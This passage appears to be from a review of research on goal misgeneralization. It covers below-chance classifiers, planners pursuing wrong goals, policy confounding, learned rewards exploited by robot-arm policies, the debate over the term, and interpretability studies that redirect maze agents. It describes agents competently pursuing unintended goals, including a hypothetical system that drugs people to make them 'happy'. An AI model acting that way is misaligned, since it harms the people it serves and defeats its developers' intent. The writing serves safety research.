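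*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds a test based on what the system knows. Under this test, a harmful output is misaligned if the reason for it lies inside the system or its training, even if researchers could find that reason only by examining the network's internal activity. If the reason lies in circumstances nobody told the system about, the output is a mistake, as when a system tells a joke about death to a user who, unknown to it, is at a funeral. The paper's first example of misalignment is a system that wrongly rejects loan applications from minority groups because part of the model responds to the applicant's group. By this test, a classifier that called a harmless lesion malignant because of a ruler in the image would also be misaligned, whether or not anyone could quickly tune it to recognise tumours.

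## Does competent pursuit of a wrong goal make a separate kind of failure?

If a classifier can be misaligned because it relies on a ruler in a photograph, misalignment alone doesn't set goal misgeneralization apart. Alignment researchers have instead distinguished it by the damage a competent failure can do, the effect of better planning, and the kind of rule the system learned. Experiments on classifiers and other agents challenge all three arguments.

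### Scoring below chance

An agent that has lost its skills tends to do about as badly as one that moves at random, but an agent that keeps its skills and pursues a wrong goal can do far worse, as the one that followed the anti-expert did. If nothing but a wrong goal could push a system below chance, a score below chance would be good evidence of goal misgeneralization.

But classifiers can score below chance too. In the invented example, the snow rule got only 30 of the 100 new photographs right, and *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a real network that did worse. The experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, switched the class of a quarter of the images at random, then coloured every image red or green. The colour matched the class in 80% of the images in one training set and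 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

| Method | Accuracy on training sets | Accuracy on test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for the group of digits and one for the colour. Predicting from the digit alone is right 75% of the time in both training and test, while predicting from the colour alone is right 85% of the time across the two training sets and 10% of the time in the test. When the two bits disagree in training, the colour is more often right, so no combination of them can beat 85% on fresh images of the training kind. The network's 87.4% training accuracy probably means that it also memorised some training images, and its 17.1% test accuracy suggests that the digit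 had a little influence. In *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), ordinary training again did worse than random guessing on the reversed colours.

If a network is right 17.1% of the time on a question with two answers, reversing all its answers would make it right 82.9% of the time, which is more than a perfect reader of digits could score. The network can still read colours, but the colours now indicate the wrong answers. Explaining this doesn't require crediting the network with a goal.

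The coin game, the standard example of goal misgeneralization, doesn't produce a score below chance. The coin is the only source of reward, so an agent can't score less than zero, and an agent that moves at random would score close to zero because it would rarely get past the obstacles and reach the coin. So goal misgeneralization doesn't require a score below chance, and other kinds of failure can produce one too.

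The argument is stronger for outcomes that take many steps to bring about. Suppose a disaster happens only if an agent makes ten particular moves in a row, with four moves to choose from each time. An agent moving at random makes them about once in a million attempts. A competent agent whose wrong goal requires those moves makes them every time. If an agent loses 1,000 points when the disaster happens, the random agent loses a thousandth of a point per attempt on average and the competent one loses all 1,000. The classifier's mistakes on different images don't build on one another in this way.

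A system that had only memorised the ten moves would be just as dangerous until something blocked its path, whereas an agent with general skills would go round the obstacle. This is the difference between the colour network and the agents that alignment researchers worry about. It affects how severe and persistent the failure is, but it doesn't show that the failure has a different cause.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues measure regret, which is how far an agent's expected return falls short of the best that any policy could get, rather than comparing the agent with chance. They add that optimizing a misspecified goal often leads to arbitrarily low return, but their definition also covers an agent that falls only moderately short.

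### A better model of the world and a worse result

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann make a different argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, using an imagined agent that plans with two learned models. The transition model, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, predicts the next situation from the current one and an action. The reward model, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, predicts how much reward a situation brings. Improving the transition model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, the same improvement could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

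PlaNet, an agent published in 2018, has this structure. At each step, it estimates the current situation and generates many possible sequences of actions. Its transition model predicts where each sequence would lead, and its reward model estimates the total reward along the way. PlaNet uses these results to refine its plan before acting.

Suppose one corridor leads to a coin and another to a bare wall, and the transition model correctly predicts which is which with probability $m$. An agent with the right reward model reaches the coin with probability $m$, while an agent whose reward model values the wall instead reaches the coin with probability $1 - m$. Raising $m$ from 0.6 to 0.95 increases the first agent's chance of reaching the coin from 60% to 95% and reduces the second's from 40% to 5%.

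Better detection of snow lowers the snow classifier's score, just as a better transition model lowers the second agent's. A perfect snow detector gets 30 of the 100 new photographs right. Suppose a poorer detector misreads the ground in a fifth of those 30 and a fifth of the other 70. It gets 24 of the 30 right, plus 14 of the 70 where its mistake about the snow happens to give the right animal, for a total of 38.

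The two cases still differ in what a developer would want to improve. A developer building a wolf detector would not deliberately make it better at detecting snow. The transition model, however, is useful whatever goal the agent pursues, so a developer would want to improve it and may not notice that the improvement serves the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues' warning that ordinary improvements can backfire therefore depends on the agent having a general skill that is separate from whatever determines its goal.

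That separation is less clean in planners that evaluate plans with a learned value function, which estimates the total future reward from a situation, rather than with a reward model. Ngo and colleagues want to include such agents. But a value estimate depends both on what is rewarding and on what is likely to happen next. If an agent values a corridor too highly, it may have the wrong goal, or it may have the right goal and a mistaken prediction about where the corridor leads. A better transition model might help in the second case but not in the first.

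*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers planning agents that set their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. It claims that reducing these agents' false beliefs about which targets are feasible reduces both capability misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization. Judging whether and how a target can be reached is a capability, and an agent that judges better is less likely to favour a bad target. The apparent conflict with the planner argument comes from two different uses of the word "goal". A target that the agent can't reach is a bad choice of intermediate step. The wall in the coin game is reachable, so an agent with accurate beliefs about what it can reach would still go there.

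### Goals in networks that have no planner

Most of the agents in the founding experiments had no separate reward model that could be wrong, because they learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which trains one network to choose actions directly. Ngo and colleagues therefore offer a broader definition: a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Both the prediction and the outcomes could be implicit in the network's weights.

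A sceptic could answer that the network need not contain a goal at all. Training with a reward function changes a network's parameters, but the reward function is not part of the trained network. On Shah and colleagues' behavioural definition, "the agent has the goal of reaching the wall" summarises what the agent does, so saying that its goal misgeneralized restates that its behaviour did.

The history of the coin game gives the sceptic some support. When Langosco and colleagues tested the agent on levels with a permeable wall, the description of it changed from "reach the end of the level" to "move right", although the network had not changed. If a goal were a separate part of the network, researchers should be able to find that part and say what it refers to, but here the description depended on which levels they had built.

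Still, a description that changes with new evidence can be useful. "Reach the end" correctly predicted how the agent would behave in thousands of unseen levels with different obstacles, and a list of its responses would have had to be much longer to do the same. Researchers could test the two positions against each other by trying to change what the agent heads for without changing its skills. Replacing the reward model is straightforward in PlaNet because it is a separate network, but in a single network trained end to end, researchers would first have to find the relevant part.

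Ngo and colleagues collect evidence that the ingredients can arise in trained networks:

- AlphaZero, a chess program that does search ahead, learned many concepts that human players use, including the safety of the king.
- Guez and colleagues found in 2019 that planning towards a goal can emerge in networks without an explicit planner, and that it can extend to harder problems than those in training.
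- Freeman and colleagues found in the same year that agents in a simple car-racing game had learned to predict the results of their actions as a by-product of model-free training.
- Two other teams identified representations that helped agents plan routes in unfamiliar places.

None of this shows that the ordinary game-playing agents plan. Ngo and colleagues say the extent to which existing model-free policies plan is an important open question, and that it's unclear which representations even PlaNet learned. Their argument depends only on internal goals becoming much more common, which they expect because planning uses limited data efficiently and developers will build networks that can plan. In 2022, this reason for a separate name was mostly a forecast.

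In an endnote, they also consider tightening their definition to require an internal reward, value or utility function over high-level outcomes. This would bring it close to Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimizer, but they think it is hard to say precisely what would qualify. They note that "consistently" could mean that the network must pursue the outcome even when this isn't useful for anything else. Among the early examples, the agent that collected surplus keys comes closest to meeting this requirement. But a short rule such as "head for anything that looks like a key" would explain both its detours and its attempts to reach the keys in its own inventory display.

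Internal planning would not by itself change the cause of the failure. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*, the bias towards simplicity that leads networks to shortcuts also favours general mechanisms, such as internal models of the world and the ability to learn a task from examples in a prompt. These usually improve generalization. But most predictors that fit a finite sample of data are not actually the best ones, so the general mechanisms can be spurious too, and inputs that trigger a failure will persist as models and datasets grow. If so, a network could acquire a planner with the wrong goal in much the same way as it acquires a texture detector.

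### A shortcut in the reward function or in the policy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead describe goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning but emphasizing shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. A reward function specifies which results are favoured but leaves open how to get them. If an agent's reward function is "go to the corner", we would expect it to take a new route in a new maze. An agent following the policy "turn left, then go up" would repeat those moves and might not reach the corner.

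Their formal account calls the individual mazes or situations an agent might face levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. For example, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing when the two goals are reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy gets a true return more than $C$ below the best possible. Training contains a small share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels, and deployment a larger share $\beta$.

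They then prove that if the returns lie between 0 and 1 and training accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, a share $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$ of distinguishing levels allows goal misgeneralization. Some policy that training would accept is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short on the true goal. Training accepts this policy because it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. For example, if $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.01, $\beta$ is 0.9 and $C$ is 0.8, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training can lose more than 0.72 in deployment. The theorem doesn't establish how often training picks such a policy.

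That reasoning doesn't require an agent. A classifier that is wrong on only 1% of its training photographs can be wrong on almost all of a collection made up mostly of photographs like those. The reward function matters in the definition of a distinguishing level, where it stands for a whole family of policies. The definition therefore adds to shortcut learning a way to predict behaviour in untried levels.

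### Habits that agents teach themselves

Some agent failures look like shortcuts in the policy. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a maze with a green end and a purple end, each reached by a separate path. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It earns 1 for reaching the end of that colour and loses 1 for reaching the other. It also loses 0.1 per step, so it learns to take the shortest route. The agent can remember the signal, but once it has learned the right paths it no longer needs to, because it can infer the signal's colour from the path it is on.

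Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip from one path to the other. The agents could no longer choose the correct end. An agent that relied on its position alone would reach the wrong end every time, which is worse than choosing at random.

They call the cause policy confounding, because the agent's own policy creates the false link between position and signal. In their notation, $L_8$ is the agent's position after eight steps, and $R^{\pi^*}$ is the reward under the optimal policy $\pi^*$:

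$$R^{\pi^*}(L_8 = \text{green goal}) = +1, \qquad R^{\pi^*}(do(L_8 = \text{green goal})) = \pm 1$$

An agent that has followed the policy to the green end always gets the reward, but if someone placed it there, it might have seen either signal. De Haan and colleagues used the same distinction between seeing and intervening for imitators. However, *Breaking Habits* (2025) points out that in the work on imitation, the agent doesn't help create the misleading correlation. In CoinRun, the researchers created it by fixing the coin's position.

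Suau and colleagues compared two training methods in this maze and two other simple grid worlds. PPO, the method used to train the CoinRun agents, learns only from the current policy's recent experience. Its agents at first improved on both the original and altered mazes, then got worse on the altered ones as they settled on a fixed route. DQN learns from a store of past experiences collected under many earlier policies, and its agents did well on both. When the researchers cut the store for the first maze from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, the DQN agents got worse too. The researchers say they did not investigate how far the problem occurs in more realistic settings.

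These agents are hard to place in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' scheme. In another of the grid worlds, the agent has to pick up a key at the start of a corridor and open a door at the far end. It can't see whether it has the key, and learns to infer this from its position. When Suau and colleagues started it near the door, it behaved as if it already had the key. Two descriptions predict this behavior equally well. One could say that its goal had become "go to the door", or that it still had the intended goal of opening the door but was mistaken about having the key.

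This is a serious problem for identifying a wrong goal from behaviour, because behaviour depends on goals and beliefs together. In the ice maze, it is more natural to say that the agent values the right thing but has discarded information it needs to find it, since no simple reward function over the two ends explains why it obeys the signal at the start and then ignores it. In CoinRun, it is more natural to say that the agent has the wrong goal, since the coin is usually in plain view. Suau and colleagues' examples therefore support the idea that some shortcuts belong to the policy and others to the goal. They also show that the boundary depends on which beliefs an observer is willing to attribute to the agent.

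Researchers also describe tool-using agents in terms of policy shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to answer factual questions with web search and mathematical ones by running code. The factual questions in training also contained an irrelevant cue, an empty pair of answer tags. When the researchers added the tags to a mathematical question, the agent searched the web. The paper uses an analysis from supervised learning, which groups examples by right answer and cue and compares the error on the worst group, $R_{\max}$, with the average error, $R_{\text{avg}}$. A large gap $R_{\max} - R_{\text{avg}}$ reveals reliance on the cue. "The cue triggers a search" fully describes this failure without attributing a goal to the agent.

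### Learned rewards that are literally shortcuts

There are also systems in which the reward function itself is a trained network, so a shortcut reward function is something one can inspect. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied three simulated tasks for a robot arm. Instead of writing a reward function, the developer shows pairs of trajectories $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ and records which is better. A network $r$ then learns to give the better one a higher total reward, using

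$$P(\tau_B \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(\tau_A) - r(\tau_B)}},$$

the probability that a judge prefers $\tau_B$. If the totals are 2 and 1, for example, the probability is about 73%. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the learned reward.

Tien and colleagues trained the reward networks on 52,326 preferences, which they generated from a known true reward so that they could check the result. For comparison, they trained a second policy directly on the true reward.

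| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on held-out preferences | Learned reward's score for its own policy and for the comparison policy | Success rate of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 45.0 and 3.4 | 10.0% and 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 277.2 and 124.0 | 60.3% and 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 and 10.3 | 1.3% and 97.0% |

The policies pursued the learned rewards successfully, scoring higher on them than the policies that actually solved the tasks. In the first task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. In the second, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Almost all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, so the network had learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. If positions in front of the mouth are positive, moving from 10 to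 2 reduces both. A spoon at −10, behind the head, is as far from the mouth as one at 10, but it scores best because its signed difference is the lowest of the three.

This is literally competent pursuit of a wrong goal, and the wrong goal is encoded in a separate network. Tien and colleagues nevertheless distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. They say that term assumes the true reward is present throughout training, whereas here the learned reward is wrong before the policy is trained on it. They class their case as causal confusion. Langosco and colleagues would also exclude it from goal misgeneralization, because the policy scores highly on the reward it was given.

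The literature's terms fit awkwardly with the distinction between shortcut rewards and shortcut policies. When a shortcut reward function demonstrably exists, the literature calls the failure causal confusion or reward misidentification. It uses "goal misgeneralization" for cases like CoinRun, where an observer infers the reward function from the agent's behaviour. In the first kind of case, the learned reward went wrong through ordinary supervised learning. A network trained on labelled pairs passed its held-out test by using a feature that merely correlated with the right one, which is how Geirhos and colleagues describe a shortcut.

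Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, say that the literature usually treats causal confusion as a cause of complete failure to learn goal-directed behaviour. They argue that it can also make agents optimize for incorrect goals, "i.e. goal misgeneralization", and give CoinRun as the example. On this account, causal confusion is an error in learning, and goal misgeneralization is one of its possible results.

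In one of their tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, although the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. Chen and colleagues found that performance depended mainly on how many of five training runs ended with a reward for the spurious feature. On a version of the task with lava to avoid, the standard method's return averaged 8.70 with a standard deviation of 12.83. Depending on the random seed, the same method could learn the right goal or the wrong one. D'Amour and colleagues call this pattern underspecification, so all three older names apply to this failure, as does goal misgeneralization.

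### The dispute over the word

Some alignment researchers accept that these failures matter but object to the word "misgeneralization". A 2023 argument over the word began with two imagined systems that were trained to make people happy and seemed to behave well in training. The first has one clear concept of happiness, which matches the human one in ordinary cases but differs in extreme ones, so a powerful version might keep people isolated and drugged. The second has a mixture of goals, none of them happiness, that happened to balance in training but stop balancing when conditions change.

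Critics object that "misgeneralization" covers two problems that need different solutions. Solving the first requires the system's concept to match the intended one even in extreme cases, while solving the second requires getting the system to care about a particular concept at all. The word fits the second especially badly because it suggests that the system had the right idea and extended it wrongly. People who use contraception haven't misapplied a concept of genetic fitness, since evolution never gave them one as an aim. The critics also fear that the word makes the problem sound like a lack of skill, which smarter systems would overcome. A capable system may well understand what people mean by happiness and still pursue something else.

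One reply is that the first system isn't an example of goal misgeneralization. If a developer rewards a system for making people happy and it does so by drugging them, it may still be doing well on its training objective, so the fault lies in the reward. Another reply is that "goal" here refers only to the behavioural goal, the one an observer would use to predict the system, and not to any inner aim. On that reading, the coin-game agent and the husky classifier are analogous, since in each case two descriptions predicted the behaviour in training equally well. The second reply justifies the term, but it also removes much of the reason to treat goal misgeneralization as a separate kind of failure.

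One could also reply that the two imagined systems differ only in degree. The system with one wrong goal and the system with a thousand small ones have both failed to acquire the right goal, and it isn't obvious what would count as a single goal. The same problem arises for classifiers, since the Waterbirds network relied partly on the bird and partly on the background.

Other people in the debate compared "misgeneralization" with "misbehave", which only means acting differently from what the maker wanted. Someone suggested "malgeneralization", which would avoid implying that there is a natural correct generalization but might sound like an accusation of malice. That implication is less of a problem in CoinRun, where the reward function determines how the agent should have behaved in any level. An objective such as predicting the next word of human-written text is undefined in situations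 where no such text exists, so anyone who says that a model has misgeneralized there must first define the right answer.

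## What the learned goals turned out to be, 2023 to 2026

Both sides of that debate argued mostly from how agents behaved. From 2023 on, several teams looked inside networks for a part that redirects the agent without impairing its skills, or trained the same agent many times to see whether it learned the same goal each time. Two of these teams reused mazes from Langosco and colleagues. In one maze, the agent had preferred a yellow gem to a red line, and in the other it had gone to the corner instead of the cheese.

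### Yellow, red and green

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to reproduce the yellow gem result and found a weakness in the original test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives a 64 by 64 version, in which each square of a 25-square-wide maze is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the gem disappeared only about a fifth of the time, but the red line disappeared about half the time, and in those levels the agent could hardly have chosen it.

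They built a simpler version with mazes of 5 by 5 squares, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. Their first agent again preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

They then trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the training mazes. They tested each agent in the same 1,000 new mazes, each containing two objects, and recorded which object it reached first and how long it took. A trained agent needs about 4 steps and a random one about 96, so a high average would indicate a loss of skill. An agent on its way to one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a complete preference.

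Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents kept their skills and strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. The agents seemed to choose by colour in the first test, and many seemed to choose by shape in the second, although their training was the same.

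The explanation is that the agent receives the image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so there are two ways to detect a yellow line.

| Object on a black background | Red channel shows | Green channel shows |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (goal in training) | a line | a line |
| Yellow gem | a gem | a gem |
| Red line | a line | nothing |
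| Green line | nothing | a line |

An agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. A green line looks to it just like the yellow line from training, so it prefers that line to the gem. An agent that relies on the red channel does the opposite in both tests. The 100 agents saw textured backgrounds, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the textures' uneven colours explained why so few chose the red line. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

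If the explanation is right, the agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$), less than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well. Another 100 agents learned to find a red line on black, which appears in only one color channel. The researchers expected no misgeneralization here and could not explain why the agents split roughly evenly between preferring a yellow line and preferring a red gem.

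Underspecification fits these results best of the four names, and the researchers use the term themselves. The same training procedure produced agents that were equally good at the task but chose different objects elsewhere, as D'Amour and colleagues had found with copies of image classifiers. "The agent wants yellow things" was a poor description of most of these agents.

### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to find a white line, which appears in all three colour channels and so can be detected in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than a random agent when both objects were lines of a single pure colour.

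Sorting 512 agents by many measures will turn up some outliers, but a competent agent's strong preference over 1,000 mazes is not measurement noise. A researcher who trained five agents would have about a 1% chance of including a type that occurs once in 512. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that an explanation of a model's behaviour may hold only for that particular trained copy.

### Cheese and corner in the same network

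In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied the cheese maze. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks on it, placing the cheese at random within a corner region whose size ranged from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares across the networks. Mini and colleagues focused on the network trained with the 5-by-5 region. They collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and the agent had to choose, at some square, between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner.

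The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so this network did not simply ignore the cheese, although the two networks with the smallest training regions never pursued it outside the top right 5-by-5 squares. To find out what determined whether the agent reached the cheese, the researchers predicted each outcome from the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, and from the distance between the choice point and the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. These predictions were right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances removed a little over a third of the errors.

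An agent that only wanted to arrive quickly would respond to the number of steps and not the straight-line distance, so the researchers took the influence of straight-line distance as a sign that seeing the cheese nearby attracts the agent. This effect was the least consistent of the three. In 13 of the networks, more steps and a greater distance from the corner always made the agent less likely to go for the cheese. A greater straight-line distance from the choice point did so in nine of those networks, made no difference in three and had the opposite effect in one.

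Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, reached a similar view using a simple environment in which they could explicitly tell the agent to pursue some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment act like an instruction about which goal to pursue, but they offer this as an attempted explanation and call the agents' choices "often inexplicable".

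Describing a mixture as one wrong goal is as hard here as it was for the Waterbirds classifier. One could also describe the 5-by-5 network as having a single conditional goal, such as "go to the cheese if it is close, and otherwise to the corner". We can't tell from its behaviour alone which description is better.

### Redirecting the agent from inside

Mini and colleagues therefore examined the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from image to action. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. By looking at the grids, they found 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was.

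To test what these channels did, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the values of the 11 channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely action at the choice point in 11% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in different places, the swap changed it in 40%. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

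Then they edited the network directly, setting one of the 32,768 activations at that stage to +5.5. This edit to a single channel often made the agent go to the corresponding place in the maze and ignore the real cheese. It didn't work everywhere, and places far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

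This is close to the test the sceptics' position calls for. Without any retraining, the agent kept its ability to get through a maze but used it to reach a different destination. But the edited channels carry the position of the cheese, so the edit may have changed what the agent detected rather than its goal. Putting a second piece of cheese in the maze would also redirect the agent without changing its goal.

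Another experiment supports this reading. The researchers measured how the network's activations differed with and without the cheese, and called this difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted it from the activations, the agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, and in most of the mazes they show, it behaved just as if they had hidden the cheese. Adding the vector did not make it more likely to go for the cheese. They made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version whose path reached further into the top right. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. If the network had a simple adjustable value for each place, adding and subtracting should have had opposite effects on the agent's behavior.

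When the researchers applied both changes at once, they got both effects, so the influences of cheese and corner are at least partly separate inside the network. Of the experiments in this period, this one most supports using the word "goal". The network could recognise the cheese and find its way there, which is the capability Shah and colleagues require, but in some mazes it used the same skills to go elsewhere.

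### A score for every object

Mini and colleagues explained one family of networks after training. Brown and Young tried to predict, from an agent's training history alone, what it would pursue in new situations. Their agents learned to reach an object in random mazes of 8 by 8 squares. The object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, for 12 possible goals. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of every agent on each of the eight red or black goals, which gave 108 agents in all. Adding agents that had seen a second, worthless object during training brought the total to 298.

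For the tests, the researchers added a new colour, green, and two new shapes. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers counted how often it reached one object first, the other first, or neither.

Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been a jumble. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$ for each agent, as chess players have ratings, with

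$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 400 points, for example, means the agent picks $A$ ten times out of eleven. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, averaged over the larger set of agents and excluding near-ties, in which the two objects' rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

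An agent's choices are therefore fairly consistent. That makes "the agent prefers crosses" a useful summary, but it does not show that the agent has a goal in any richer sense. A network that went to whichever object more closely resembled its training goal would also produce a consistent ranking, and so would a classifier's confidence in its labels.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. There were exceptions; for example, an agent trained on red diamonds responded much more to red than to diamonds.

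Agents also kept goals they had learned early. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two stages shared a feature, as with red diamonds followed by red crosses, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for the shared feature, and the agent learned to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young compare this with gradient starvation, in which easily learned features suppress a network's learning of others.

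### Predicting a goal from a training history

Their method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces each network of 4.8 million parameters with a list $w$ of ten numbers. An object's features are a list $\phi$ of ones and zeros, one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. The object's value to the agent is $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ describes how readily agents learn about each feature and how learning about one affects another. If the object is alone in the maze, the model predicts that the agent will reach it with probability $p = e^v/(1+e^v)$.

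The method then simulates training on a goal $g$ by changing $w$ to increase

$$J = p + \tau\, h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second rewards some randomness and keeps the value from growing for ever. The slope of $J$ with respect to $v$ is $(1 - \tau v)\,p(1-p)$, which is zero when $v = 1/\tau$. Brown and Young's fitted value of $\tau$ is 0.698, so training to completion brings the goal's value to 1.43, and the model predicts that the agent will reach it about 81% of the time. Starting from $w_0$, the final list is

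$$w = w_0 + \left(\frac{\tau^{-1} - \phi^{(g)} \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^T \phi^{(g)} \rVert^2}\right) S^T \phi^{(g)}.$$

All the lists that give the goal a value of $1/\tau$ form a flat surface, and training projects $w$ onto it, moving $w$ to the nearest point. The agent's values change only as much as the new goal requires, which is why it keeps its old ones.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. It ignores the interactions between features, starts all values at zero, and uses rounded strengths from the fitted model: 4.5 for red, 8.9 for cross and 3.5 for diamond. The formula then divides the value the goal still lacks among its features in proportion to their strengths. For an agent trained only on red crosses, red gets $1.43 \times 4.5/13.4 = 0.48$ and cross gets 0.95.

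Now suppose the agent first learns to reach red diamonds. Red gets a value of $1.43 \times 4.5/8 = 0.81$ and diamond gets 0.63. When training switches to red crosses, the new goal already has a value of 0.81 because it is red, so it is only 0.63 short. Red gets 0.21 of that remainder and cross gets 0.42.

| Training (simplified model) | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
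| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

The second row has all the effects that Brown and Young saw in their agents. Diamond keeps its value, red grows stronger, and cross ends up with less than half the value it would have had without the first stage. The third row shows why order can matter. In the second row, a red diamond is still worth slightly more than a red cross, 1.65 against 1.43, even though red crosses were the latest goal.

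The full model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error with KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted frequencies of the three outcomes match the observed ones.

| Prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| All three outcomes equally likely | 0.368 |
| Model that uses only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| Model that ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
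| Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices | 0.092 |

The last row shows the best result possible for any method that gives each object one score. Latent policy gradients close nearly four fifths of the gap between uninformed guessing and that limit. The order of the training stages contributes very little to this, although it clearly matters in some pairs of agents. Fitted only to agents with a single stage of training, the model still predicted the two-stage agents much better than guessing did, with an error of 0.185 compared with 0.378 for guessing.

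### Chance or training history

Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the choice of colour channel arbitrary, while Brown and Young find preferences that follow from training. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 89.73% figure measures consistency within each agent. An agent that happened to rely on the green channel could be perfectly consistent and still differ from a copy that relied on the red one.

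The conflict is real where Brown and Young predict preferences from the training history, since a history can't predict what the seed decides. They trained each agent with a single seed and say that having many similar training histories serves a similar purpose to using many seeds. Their results give this some support, because 57 shared numbers predicted agents left out of the fitting with an error of 0.153, almost the same as on the full set. That could not have happened if chance had decided most preferences. But the remaining error could come from the model's simplifications or from the seed, and one agent per history isn't enough to tell which. Training on some of the same histories with many seeds would separate the two.

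The tasks also differed in that yellow gave an agent a choice between two color channels, whereas red, blue and green each use one. Agents may consistently prefer one feature if the features differ in strength, but their preference may depend on the random seed if the strengths are nearly equal. This explanation is uncertain, because agents trained on a red line split evenly even though their goal used a single channel.

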